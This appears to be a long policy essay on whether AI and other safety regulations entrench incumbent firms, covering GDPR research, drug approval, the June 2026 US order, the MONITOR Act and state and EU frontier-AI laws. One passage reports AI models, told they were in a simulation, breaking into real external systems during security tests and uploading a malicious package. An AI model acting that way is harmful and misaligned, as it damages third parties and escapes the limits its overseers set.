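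Under the GDPR, a website shares legal responsibility for what its vendors do with personal data. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, argue that it may therefore prefer a large vendor that can handle a legal challenge. The law also makes it less risky to move data within one big company than between two small ones. Lawmakers could easily overlook these advantages, because no clause of the law mentions them.

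The shifts were modest, however. By the end of 2018 overall concentration was back where it had started, though advertising services were still 6.3% more concentrated. Peukert and colleagues followed 110,000 websites and found that Google's share rose by 0.4 percentage points in advertising and 1.4 in analytics, but fell by 1.1 in video. They do not claim that the law caused the changes. The effect may have been the opposite in social media, where *Data rule hanging over platform competition* (Yang, 2025) found that the GDPR reduced concentration between 2015 and 2020.

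*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store and concluded that GDPR drove out about a third of them and halved the arrival of new ones. The French privacy regulator, CNIL, objects in a discussion paper, *GDPR* (2025), that the study partly measured Google's own actions in its store. If so, the law's effect on app makers depended on how Google, a much larger company, chose to apply it.

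CNIL enforces the GDPR and has an interest in defending it, but several of its other criticisms are fair. Most of the research concerns online advertising, where the law was bound to hurt most. Websites outside Europe also changed their behavior, which makes them unreliable as a comparison group. Few researchers have tried to measure the benefits to the people whose data the law protects.

CNIL is less convincing when it argues that the law can't be both costly and poorly enforced in one country at the same time. A cautious firm may spend heavily on compliance while its careless competitor spends nothing. The web-technology industry went without a fine until the end of 2020, which may be one reason websites went back to using so many vendors.

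The evidence suggests that small firms usually bear more of the burden, but that the burden may be small and have little effect on the market. A proposal passes the cost test if its cost rises with the danger, for example because only products with a dangerous feature need expensive testing. It fails if it imposes a large fixed cost on small firms whose products pose little risk. Exempting every small firm may exempt much of the danger, and a rule can look cheap because few firms comply with it.

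### Access

This test requires listing everything a newcomer would need to comply and identifying who owns each item. The list might include product samples, technical documents, test data, a patented procedure or membership in a certification scheme. If a competitor owns something on the list, the rule should set a deadline and a price for providing access to it. No such terms existed before the CREATES Act, so Celgene and Actelion could withhold samples.

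The test is harder to apply to information than to pills. Williams and colleagues note that a company modifying someone else's AI model may not know enough about the original to judge the risks its changes create. A law that made the company responsible for those risks would also have to give it a way to get that information. Lawmakers could instead make the original developer prevent dangerous modifications, but the developer could then also forbid harmless ones, including those made by its competitors.

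The owner may have a good reason to refuse, such as fear of a lawsuit if the newcomer injures someone, and even honest firms will resist a rule that doesn't address such concerns. Critics can also blame a rule for an obstacle it didn't create. For instance, repealing the drug-safety programs would not have stopped brand companies from withholding samples through private contracts.

### Delay

The effect of a review delay depends mostly on how much each month of waiting is worth to the firms already selling and how many months an applicant can survive. A start-up that spends $2 million a month and has $24 million in the bank would use up $18 million during a nine-month review, before it sold anything. The same nine months may be profitable for an incumbent whose older product stays on sale.

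A deadline helps only if something happens when the agency misses it. The law might let the product go on sale, let the applicant ask a court for a decision, or do nothing. Automatic approval is sensible for a product that the agency can easily recall, but reckless for one that could do permanent harm. A deadline is also less useful if competitors can restart it, as ViroPharma did. Section 505(q) passes this test because its deadline is fixed, although meeting it took FDA staff away from other work.

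Delay can be useful because a careful agency learns while it waits, as in Carpenter's model. Delay can also hurt an incumbent more than anyone else if the incumbent has the next product ready for review.

### Control

Much of the answer to this question is in the lists of voting members and their employers, the conflict-of-interest rules, and the records of who drafted the text. The most useful record may be how often an independent official has changed or rejected a decision. If that has never happened in hundreds of decisions, either the decisions were all good or nobody was reviewing them. The FDA passes this test in the Vancocin dispute because its outside experts only advised, while the North Carolina dental board fails because it was unsupervised.

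Failing the control test is a reason to look harder at a decision, but the decision may still be right. Passing doesn't guarantee impartiality, because an independent official may depend on the industry for information or hope to work there later. Carpenter's model shows that even a regulator with no such ties can favor the firms it knows.

### Correction

A remedy has to arrive while the shut-out firm is still in business. Hydrolevel had already gone out of business when it won its case, and the generic makers that wanted samples of Tracleer waited years for a settlement. The CREATES Act works better for entrants because a court can order delivery of samples before it rules on any monetary award.

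Publication lets outsiders notice an error that a firm can't afford to fight, as ASME, which writes the boiler code, found after the Hydrolevel affair. A regulator can also publish how many applications it received from large and small firms, how long each took, and how many it refused. A review date then requires someone to look at the figures.

Incumbents can use all of these devices to their advantage, as they did with the citizen petition. Expiration dates also put effective rules at risk. When a rule works, few injuries occur, so it may look unnecessary by the time of the review, and the regulated industry will be far better represented at the hearing than the people the rule protects.

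### Combining the answers

The number of tests a rule passes doesn't show how good the rule is. Suppose a rule required every firm to send the government a one-page form that prevents nothing. It would fail on harm and on alternatives, since having no rule would be just as safe, but it would pass the other five tests. The Thalomid program, as it worked before the CREATES Act, passes on harm and control and arguably on cost. It fails on access, delay and correction. It also fails on alternatives, because it made a joint program the normal route. The form passes more tests, even though only the Thalomid program prevented birth defects.

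*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* rates how strongly an AI policy proposal emphasizes each of five goals, including safety and competition, and leaves readers to decide how much each goal should count.

Taking the questions in order makes more sense. If neither evidence nor a plausible mechanism supports the claimed harm, lawmakers should drop the rule, and the remaining answers hardly matter. If the harm is real and a version that excludes fewer firms would be as safe, they should choose that version. They can then look for ways to fix the rule's other failures, though most fixes have drawbacks.

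| Failed test | Possible repair | What the repair may cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Public funding for tests, or charges that rise with risk | Tax money, and disputes over which products are risky |
| Access | A duty to supply at a fair price, or a separate route to compliance | Legal risk for the supplier, duplicate paperwork |
| Delay | A deadline that competitors can't restart | Rushed decisions, or less time for other work |
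| Control | Competitors advise and an independent official decides | Salaries for officials who understand the field |
| Correction | Fast appeals, published decisions, a review date | More filings, including abusive ones |

A rule can greatly improve safety and also strongly entrench incumbents, so lawmakers have to estimate the two effects separately. If a rule prevents $200 million of harm a year but costs buyers $120 million through weaker competition, its net benefit is $80 million a year, and rejecting it would be a mistake. A revision that cuts the cost to buyers to $20 million but allows $10 million of that harm would raise the net benefit to $170 million. If the revision allowed $110 million of harm instead, the net benefit would be only $70 million, and lawmakers should keep the original rule.

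Real estimates will be much rougher than this, but even rough ones would have distinguished the Thalomid program, which Congress was right to repair, from the dental board's letters, which had almost no safety benefit to preserve.

### When an incumbent supports or opposes a rule

People often judge a rule by who is lobbying for it. Suppose there is an even chance that a proposed rule mainly protects incumbents. The leading company supports 60% of rules of that kind. It also supports 40% of the rules that mainly protect the public, perhaps because it wants buyers to trust the product or prefers one national rule to fifty. Learning that it supports this rule raises the chance that the rule is protectionist to

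(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 60%

and learning that it opposes the rule lowers the chance to 40%. Nobody knows the true percentages, but they would have to be much further apart before a company's position settled anything.

A company's opposition to a law is hard to interpret because the law can hurt the company and still help it against its competitors. Google lost business when websites cut back on outside services after the GDPR, but in advertising and analytics its competitors lost more. Frey and Presidente report that Facebook doubled its spending on lobbying in the EU in 2017, and hired about 1,000 engineers, managers and lawyers in response to the law. A company might well fight such a law and later benefit because small rivals couldn't afford the same staff.

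The clauses a company asks for are better evidence than its overall position. An incumbent that wants stricter tests and will put its own products through them deserves a hearing, but if it wants an exemption for products already on sale, lawmakers have reason to go back to the harm test.

### Harms without a track record

The tests can err toward weak rules, because a rule's drawbacks are usually easier to measure than its benefits. Companies can report what they spend on compliance, and economists can measure market concentration within a week, but nobody can count the accidents a rule prevented. The imbalance is worst when the technology is new. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* describes this as the Collingridge dilemma: governments can change a technology's course most easily at the start, when they know least about its effects, and by the time they understand them, change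 has become difficult.

Thalidomide shows the risk of requiring evidence of past injuries. When a company applied to sell it in the United States in 1960, nobody had yet linked it to birth defects. Under a strict reading of the harm test, there would have been no evidence of the drug's most important danger, and under the delay test, the FDA's long review would have counted against the approval requirement.

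When a harm has never happened, there are no injury records to show how likely it is, so lawmakers have to estimate its probability. The decision to adopt a rule can depend on that estimate. Suppose a disaster would cost $50 billion, and a rule costing $60 million a year would prevent one in five such disasters. If the chance of a disaster is 1% a year, the rule prevents an average of $100 million of damage annually, which is more than it costs. If the chance is 0.1%, the rule prevents only $10 million a year, which is less than it costs.

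Laboratory experiments, near misses and a well-understood mechanism of harm should count as evidence, and should count for more when the harm would be permanent. Lawmakers can also start with rules that produce the missing evidence, such as mandatory testing or incident reports, which usually exclude fewer firms than a ban.

Accepting weaker evidence makes it easier for an incumbent to invent a danger. One safeguard is to require whoever raises a safety concern to state in advance what finding would settle it. ViroPharma's concern about diseased guts deserved an answer in 2006. Once the FDA's outside experts voted in 2009, the company should have had to produce clinical data or drop its objection.

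## Government approval before an AI model is released

Some of the companies that an AI licensing law would bind supported the idea early. In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked Congress for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, soon said much the same. Congress never created the agency, but in June 2026 the Trump administration began holding back powerful models without a licensing law or published rules.

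### Whether a license enriches incumbents

*Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), published by the think tank Brookings, makes the usual objection to Altman's idea. Its author, Tom Wheeler, chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees more than three million licenses to use the airwaves. Lawmakers had hoped broadcast licenses would promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices. The industry gradually got the duties attached to those licenses weakened or removed, while the license holders kept their protection from competitors. Wheeler expects an AI license to become the same kind of "golden ticket".

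Radio licensing is an imperfect comparison for AI licensing. Two radio stations can't use the same frequency in the same town, so licensing one shuts out the other, but a regulator can approve any number of AI models. An AI license would work more like drug approval, where the barrier is the time and money that approval takes. That barrier still favors incumbents, but a quicker, cheaper review would lower it.

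Wheeler also doubted that licensing would work. The FCC once shut down a pirate radio station that consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic, and he thought free, modifiable AI models would make unlicensed AI just as easy to run. He accepted Altman's proposals for standards and a new agency to enforce them, and rejected only the license for a few large developers. He wanted the standards to address the effects of all AI systems. He expected fraud and discrimination to matter long before any "hypothetical apocalypse". That was a reasonable view in early 2024, but the most advanced models have since done harm of a kind that rules against fraud and discrimination don't address.

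### Where drug approval fits AI

Daniel Carpenter, whose model explained why an honest FDA would still favor familiar firms, wrote *An FDA for AI?* (2024) with Carson Ezell. The paper defines approval regulation as a system that requires experiments and makes a government license depend at least partly on the results. It gives several reasons to think that a simple copy of this system would suit frontier AI badly.

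AI models are harder to approve before release than drugs, partly because a regulator has to know what the product is. A tablet has a fixed recipe, but a developer can change a model every few weeks, and a model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous once it can run software. Drug trials measure risks that doctors can count, whereas nobody knows the odds of many AI harms or has a full list of them. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. Most of the harm from a bad drug falls on the patients who take it, so a trial can detect it in volunteers. Harm from an AI system can spread to people who never used it, as a computer virus does. One company may also train a model, another modify it and a third build it into a product, and a license for the first company does not control the other two.

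Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work. They suggest that governments learn from other kinds of AI regulation while testing methods improve, which might remove some of these difficulties.

In Carpenter's older model, the agency is cautious because it treats approval as irreversible. A developer that runs an AI model on its own computers can switch it off within hours, so a mistaken approval is also easier to undo than it is for a drug already in thousands of medicine cabinets, though the damage done in the meantime may still be permanent. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, since copies stay on other people's machines. The case for approval in advance is therefore strongest for open-weight models, which the Trump administration chose to leave out.

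### The order of June 2026

President Trump planned to sign an order on AI security on May 21, 2026, but postponed it, saying he disliked parts of it. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) relays reports that Trump changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Trump signed a narrower version on June 2.

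The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets out a voluntary framework for government access to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of their ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they give it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. News reports usually describe this as 30 days before release, but public release could come after the trusted partners get access.

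Section 3 of the order creates the framework and rules out reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the section still creates what an "FDA for AI" would need most, a government benchmark for dangerous abilities. The disclaimer covers only section 3, and another clause preserves every power agencies already have by law.

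Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even if it happens inside the United States. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, these rules are a strained fit for access to a model. A model's answers don't exist until a user asks for them, and the department has said that potential access does not count as a release. The department might instead have listed the models as controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

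The models returned on July 1, after 19 days. Meanwhile, on June 26, OpenAI confirmed that it would first offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organizations. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI acted under pressure from the administration and said it did not want this kind of process to "become the long-term default". This objection was not necessarily hypocritical, even though OpenAI had asked for a licensing agency in 2023, because Altman had proposed an agency with safety standards.

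Writers with very different politics agree that the Trump administration's framework is effectively mandatory. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes an involuntary preapproval regime, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as "voluntary" in name only. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) also treats it as licensing in practice.

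On August 4 the White House went through the finished AI testing framework with several companies and told them it would not publish the document. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". The administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026).

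### The safety case

The government had good reason to worry about these models. A model that finds software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, and an attacker may need only one unpatched flaw. The order gives trusted partners early access so that defenders can start first, and a clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organizations it is meant to equip. Thirty days is enough to fix many flaws, but only for organizations that have someone to install the patches.

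Events that summer provided examples of the danger. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google confirmed that their own models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

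On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and other groups cited such incidents in a letter to the Senate. They asked for binding safety standards set by the government and mandatory independent evaluation before deployment. They argued that when transparency is voluntary, companies decide how much to disclose.

The incidents are strong evidence that advanced models can do real damage, but weaker evidence for a rule that starts at release, because the break-ins happened during testing. Drug law handles the equivalent problem by requiring companies to get the FDA's permission before they first try a new drug on people. An AI license could likewise set conditions for how developers contain their models during tests. The SAFE AI Act, another federal proposal, would require testing before a company uses a model internally.

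The administration's practice therefore passes part of the harm test. It addresses a real danger and binds the companies with the strongest closed models, but it does not cover open models or, as far as the order shows, unsafe testing. It does worse on alternatives. The government could have given defenders early access without delaying the general release, or restricted only the abilities that worried it. Outsiders can't judge whether either would have been enough. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order.

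### A 30-day hold for a leader and a follower

Suppose the government holds every new frontier model for one month. A hypothetical market leader earns $3 billion a month from older models, and its new model would add 5% to that. The hold costs the company $150 million, which it can easily afford.

A hypothetical company trailing the market leader has no model on sale yet. It has $600 million in the bank, spends $100 million a month, and expects its first model to earn $80 million a month. If it releases the model on time, it loses $20 million a month and can last 30 months. If it has to wait a month, it spends $100 million with no revenue, and the remaining $500 million lasts another 25 months. The one-month delay therefore makes it run out of money four months sooner. Some of the customers it would have won also stay with the leader, which offsets part of the leader's own loss.

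The speed of AI progress seems to make waiting worse, but a hold that is really the same for everyone doesn't change the order in which models appear. The damage comes from unequal holds. METR, an organization that measures AI abilities, estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. Over *t* months the best models' horizons therefore grow by a factor of

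2^(t / 3.6)

which is about 1.21 for one month. Say the follower has a model with a horizon 15% longer than the leader's. If its review takes a month longer than the leader's, and the leader keeps up with the trend, the follower's model comes out about 5% behind.

Carpenter's model predicts such a difference between familiar and unfamiliar companies. The leader can also prepare better. The order lets developers approach the government while a model is still in development, so an experienced company could complete much of the review before the model is ready. A newcomer might learn only at the end that its model needs a review.

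Competitors outside the approval system don't have to wait to release their models. RANE warns that the new restrictions could help Chinese developers, and makers of open models gain the same advantage because the rules don't cover them. A company trailing the leaders could avoid the wait by publishing its model's weights, although it could not withdraw the model later.

The official 30-day limit offers little reassurance because it applies only to how long the government has access before the developer shares the model with partners. The order doesn't require a decision by then or set a consequence for a late one. Anthropic's 19-day withdrawal didn't follow this procedure. Anthropic had older models to sell in the meantime, but a start-up with a single model would have had no income and no idea when sales would resume.

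### Rules that only some companies know

The framework fails the access test because the government is keeping the rules secret, unlike the Celgene and Actelion cases, in which companies withheld samples from their competitors. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participating companies that will know the details. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that other companies may not opt in because they know too little about it. A developer outside this group can't tell whether its next model will count as state-of-the-art, so it can't plan its tests or tell investors when it will have something to sell.

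Officials have a reason to keep the benchmark classified, because a published test of hacking ability could show attackers what to look for. That reason doesn't extend to the rules on who has to apply, how long a review lasts and how to appeal, so the government could publish those and keep the test questions secret.

Early access could also distort competition in other industries. If a developer and the government pick the trusted partners, a chosen bank or software company gets the strongest model before its competitors do. As of August 2026, it was unclear who would qualify (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

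The practice does better on control, because the NSA's director, who decides which models are covered, sells no AI models. It fails on correction because the order creates no right that a company could enforce in court, and Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules on court review of agencies. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that secret testing rules conflict with the rule of law. Under such rules, a company that wrongly loses a month of sales may never learn which rule it supposedly broke.

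### The MONITOR Act

On December 3, 2026, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced an AI licensing bill. His office said in a news release, carried by the Targeted News Service, that the bill covers the "most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the system, and independent organizations would do the testing. Stronger state laws would remain in force. An earlier Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act* of 2024, proposed an AI Safety Review Office in the same department.

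Hashim and colleagues see the bill as a formal version of what the administration already does. But the formality matters a great deal because, under a statute, every company can know that the rules exist, and courts can normally review the regulator's decisions. These changes would fix much of what is wrong with access and correction, provided the regulator publishes its procedures.

Hashim and colleagues describe the bill's structure but not its coverage threshold, approval standard or deadline. Those three provisions largely determine how much harm any licensing law prevents and how much cost and delay it causes, and lawmakers have a real choice to make on each.

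| Provision | Possible choice | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Computing power used in training | Spares most start-ups, but binds a challenger as it catches up with the leaders |
| Coverage | Dangerous abilities shown in tests | Includes small firms with dangerous models, but firms must test to learn whether they are covered |
| Standard | Published test results to reach | Helps newcomers prepare, but the tests soon go out of date |
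| Standard | The regulator's overall judgment | Adapts to new dangers, but favors companies the regulator knows |
| Deadline | Release allowed if the regulator is late | Protects firms with one product, but lets models through when staff are short |
| Deadline | No release without a decision | Keeps unchecked models off the market, but lets a slow regulator ruin a newcomer |

The deadline for evaluation is the hardest choice. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a related proposal for mandatory evaluation by CAISI, in which CAISI could not block a release and developers could go ahead if the evaluation was late. The institute observes that such a check is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models.

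Automatic release when a review runs late would be tolerable if the developer can switch the model off and the regulator can still order its withdrawal on stated evidence, but not if the developer plans to publish the weights. Congress could also reduce late reviews by funding the regulator better. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviewers, and the agency has aimed to finish reviews by target dates. A similar system for AI would need fees that rise with revenue, to spare small developers.

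The seventh test also covers whether a rule comes up for review. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year. A threshold that Congress wrote into the statute could soon cover models that nobody considers dangerous any more, so the regulator needs the power to raise it as well as lower it.

### When the incumbents are the targets

Wheeler and other critics expected licensing to protect the leading companies, but in June 2026 the government used it against them. The most obvious winners from Anthropic's withdrawal were its American rivals and, if RANE is right, Chinese developers. Stigler advised inferring a policy's purpose from who gained, but hardly anyone would conclude that the Trump administration acted to help China.

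*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* had warned that a government might use safety powers to punish a company that had fallen out of favor. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspects this happened to Anthropic. The company had insisted on safeguards for the military use of Claude, and the administration had responded by calling it a supply chain risk. The writer doubts that the model seriously frightened officials and calls the intervention an arbitrary kind of licensing. The writer still agrees with Anthropic that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

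The limits on GPT-5.6 weaken this explanation. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) treats them as settling whether Anthropic had been singled out. But they do not rule the explanation out, because the Commerce Department compelled Anthropic, while OpenAI complied with a request. Safety and resentment could both have played a part, and without published criteria nobody outside the government can tell how much each mattered.

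There is some evidence of industry influence in the other direction, toward weaker oversight. If the reports about Sacks and the technology leaders are right, their calls helped to narrow the May order. That looks more like the "corrosive" capture that worries Carpenter and Moss than like an attempt to keep out entrants, though it would not meet their standard of proof without evidence of what the callers asked for. If the industry hoped to escape oversight, it succeeded only briefly, because the milder order was followed by an informal practice that gave companies less protection than a written rule would have.

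Companies now have more reason to want a statute. Schiff wrote in September that he was glad the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation" (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). The companies might support regulation because they fear what their models can do, want predictable treatment, or hope to slow trailing competitors.

A rule that hurts the leading companies at first can later protect them, as Viscusi suspected of the cotton-dust limit. The companies in the White House meetings are learning how the reviews work, which companies outside the meetings can't do. If the companies in the meetings later oppose publishing the rules, or ask for quicker reviews only for developers with a record of past approvals, that would be much better evidence of protectionism than anything they did in June.

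## State and EU laws that apply only above a size threshold

Several American states and the European Union have imposed duties lighter than licensing and placed the heaviest of these on the largest AI developers. Lawmakers have measured size by the computing power used to train a model, the cost of that computing, the company's revenue and its research spending. They count computing power in operations, single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication, and usually set the threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

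### SB 1047 and the claim that it would crush start-ups

California's legislature passed the first prominent bill of this kind, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. For violations that caused serious harm, the state could have sought up to 10% of the model's training cost, or up to 30% for repeat violations. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Elon Musk supported it, and Anthropic, which had obtained amendments, wrote that its benefits likely outweighed its costs.

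Opponents such as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said the bill would crush start-ups and open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. The claim about start-ups was weak as far as direct duties went, since a company that can spend $100 million training one model is hardly small. The claim about open models was stronger, because the original developer would also have had to take reasonable care over modified versions, unless someone else had spent more than $10 million on the modification. Meta could not have known what thousands of strangers would do with a model it gave away, and might have stopped publishing models that start-ups used for free. It would not have had to shut down other people's copies, though, because the shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled.

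Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because he thought it covered too little. He argued that smaller, specialized models could prove as dangerous as the expensive ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, describes a similar criticism, that a fixed threshold could eventually capture routine AI development while missing small, efficiently trained models. Lawmakers have mostly responded to the opposite objection, that the bill would hurt small developers.

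### California, New York and Illinois

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, requires developers to publish their safety practices but doesn't specify how they must build models. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 follow it closely.

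All three laws have two tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" and must publish a short report with each new model and report serious safety incidents to the state. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. It must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and report to the state on risks from models it uses internally. Catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

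Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while two industry groups, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress, lobbied against it. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits starting in 2030. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that date was meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not include the audit requirement.

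New York's bill originally set its threshold by training cost. IBM and Meta argued that the bill would put unworkable burdens on small developers. Its sponsor, Assemblyman Alex Bores, replied that it would apply only to companies spending at least $100 million to train a model, PYMNTS reported. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature narrow it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, adopted California's revenue test and cut the penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York still requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours, compared with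 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring a yearly outside audit of large frontier developers. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. That comes close to a registration system, though the state can't refuse an application on safety grounds.

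OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315. The American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, opposed it along with several trade associations, Transformer reported. TechNet, one of the associations, objected that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to the Daily Herald. Lawmakers then specified the auditors' qualifications and delayed the audits from 2027 to 2028, partly to address Anthropic's concerns.

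An Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which mostly means following the framework the developer wrote, so a company that promises little can pass easily. This is the main weakness in the case for all three laws as safety measures, although outsiders can at least read the published frameworks and see how little a company has promised.

### The Massachusetts proposal

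Massachusetts lawmakers have proposed several size thresholds. An early bill copied SB 1047's training-cost test, including the $10 million line for modifications. *Senate No. 2630* instead used $500 million in total revenue. In 2026 a House amendment, *Amendment #166 to H5562*, would have set the threshold at $500 million in revenue from AI or $1 billion a year in spending on AI research. It would also have required an independent evaluation every 180 days, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The House passed its bill without the amendment.

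The state Senate passed its own version on July 24, 2026, inside an economic development bill. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026) would require a large frontier developer to publish a risk report every 180 days, have outsiders evaluate its models at least every 120 days, and undergo a yearly audit like the one in Illinois. The evaluators would judge the danger for themselves, say whether they disagreed with the company's risk report, and publish their findings. They would also assess how far the models can automate AI research. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) notes that the state couldn't use the findings to stop development.

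Anthropic supports the Massachusetts bill, along with the advocacy groups Encode and Secure AI Project, while OpenAI and Google oppose it (PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*). OpenAI would prefer a yearly audit like the one in Illinois. Its head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, compared the Illinois audit to a car inspection and the Massachusetts bill's evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. OpenAI says the evaluations would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people.

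The Senate's text gives that argument little support. It ties evaluations to the calendar and to risk reports, and a release does not have to wait for an evaluation. Three evaluations a year would still take up staff who might otherwise be preparing a release. OpenAI's complaint about inconsistent state rules is stronger, but it would apply to any state that regulated first.

The bill would do little to protect Anthropic or OpenAI from start-ups, because it exempts start-ups. It could still raise costs more for some leading companies than for others, since those that already commission outside evaluations would have less to change. Anthropic's support and OpenAI's opposition could therefore reflect their own costs as well as their views on safety. These motives don't show whether the evaluations would work.

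By early December the House and Senate had not agreed on a joint text. The bill will lapse if they don't pass one by January 5, 2027, according to Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*.

### The European Union's presumption

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold. Under Article 51, the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on its abilities, number of users and other criteria.

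Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, give technical information to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. These duties began in August 2025. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month.

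While the EU was negotiating these rules in late 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation, and the French start-up Mistral lobbied against strict duties. In 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, and Meta refused.

| Law | Who has the fullest duties | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
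|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Begins January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Filing begins in January 2027, frameworks and audits in January 2028 |
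| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 operations, unless the Commission accepts an exception | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission can enforce since August 2026 |

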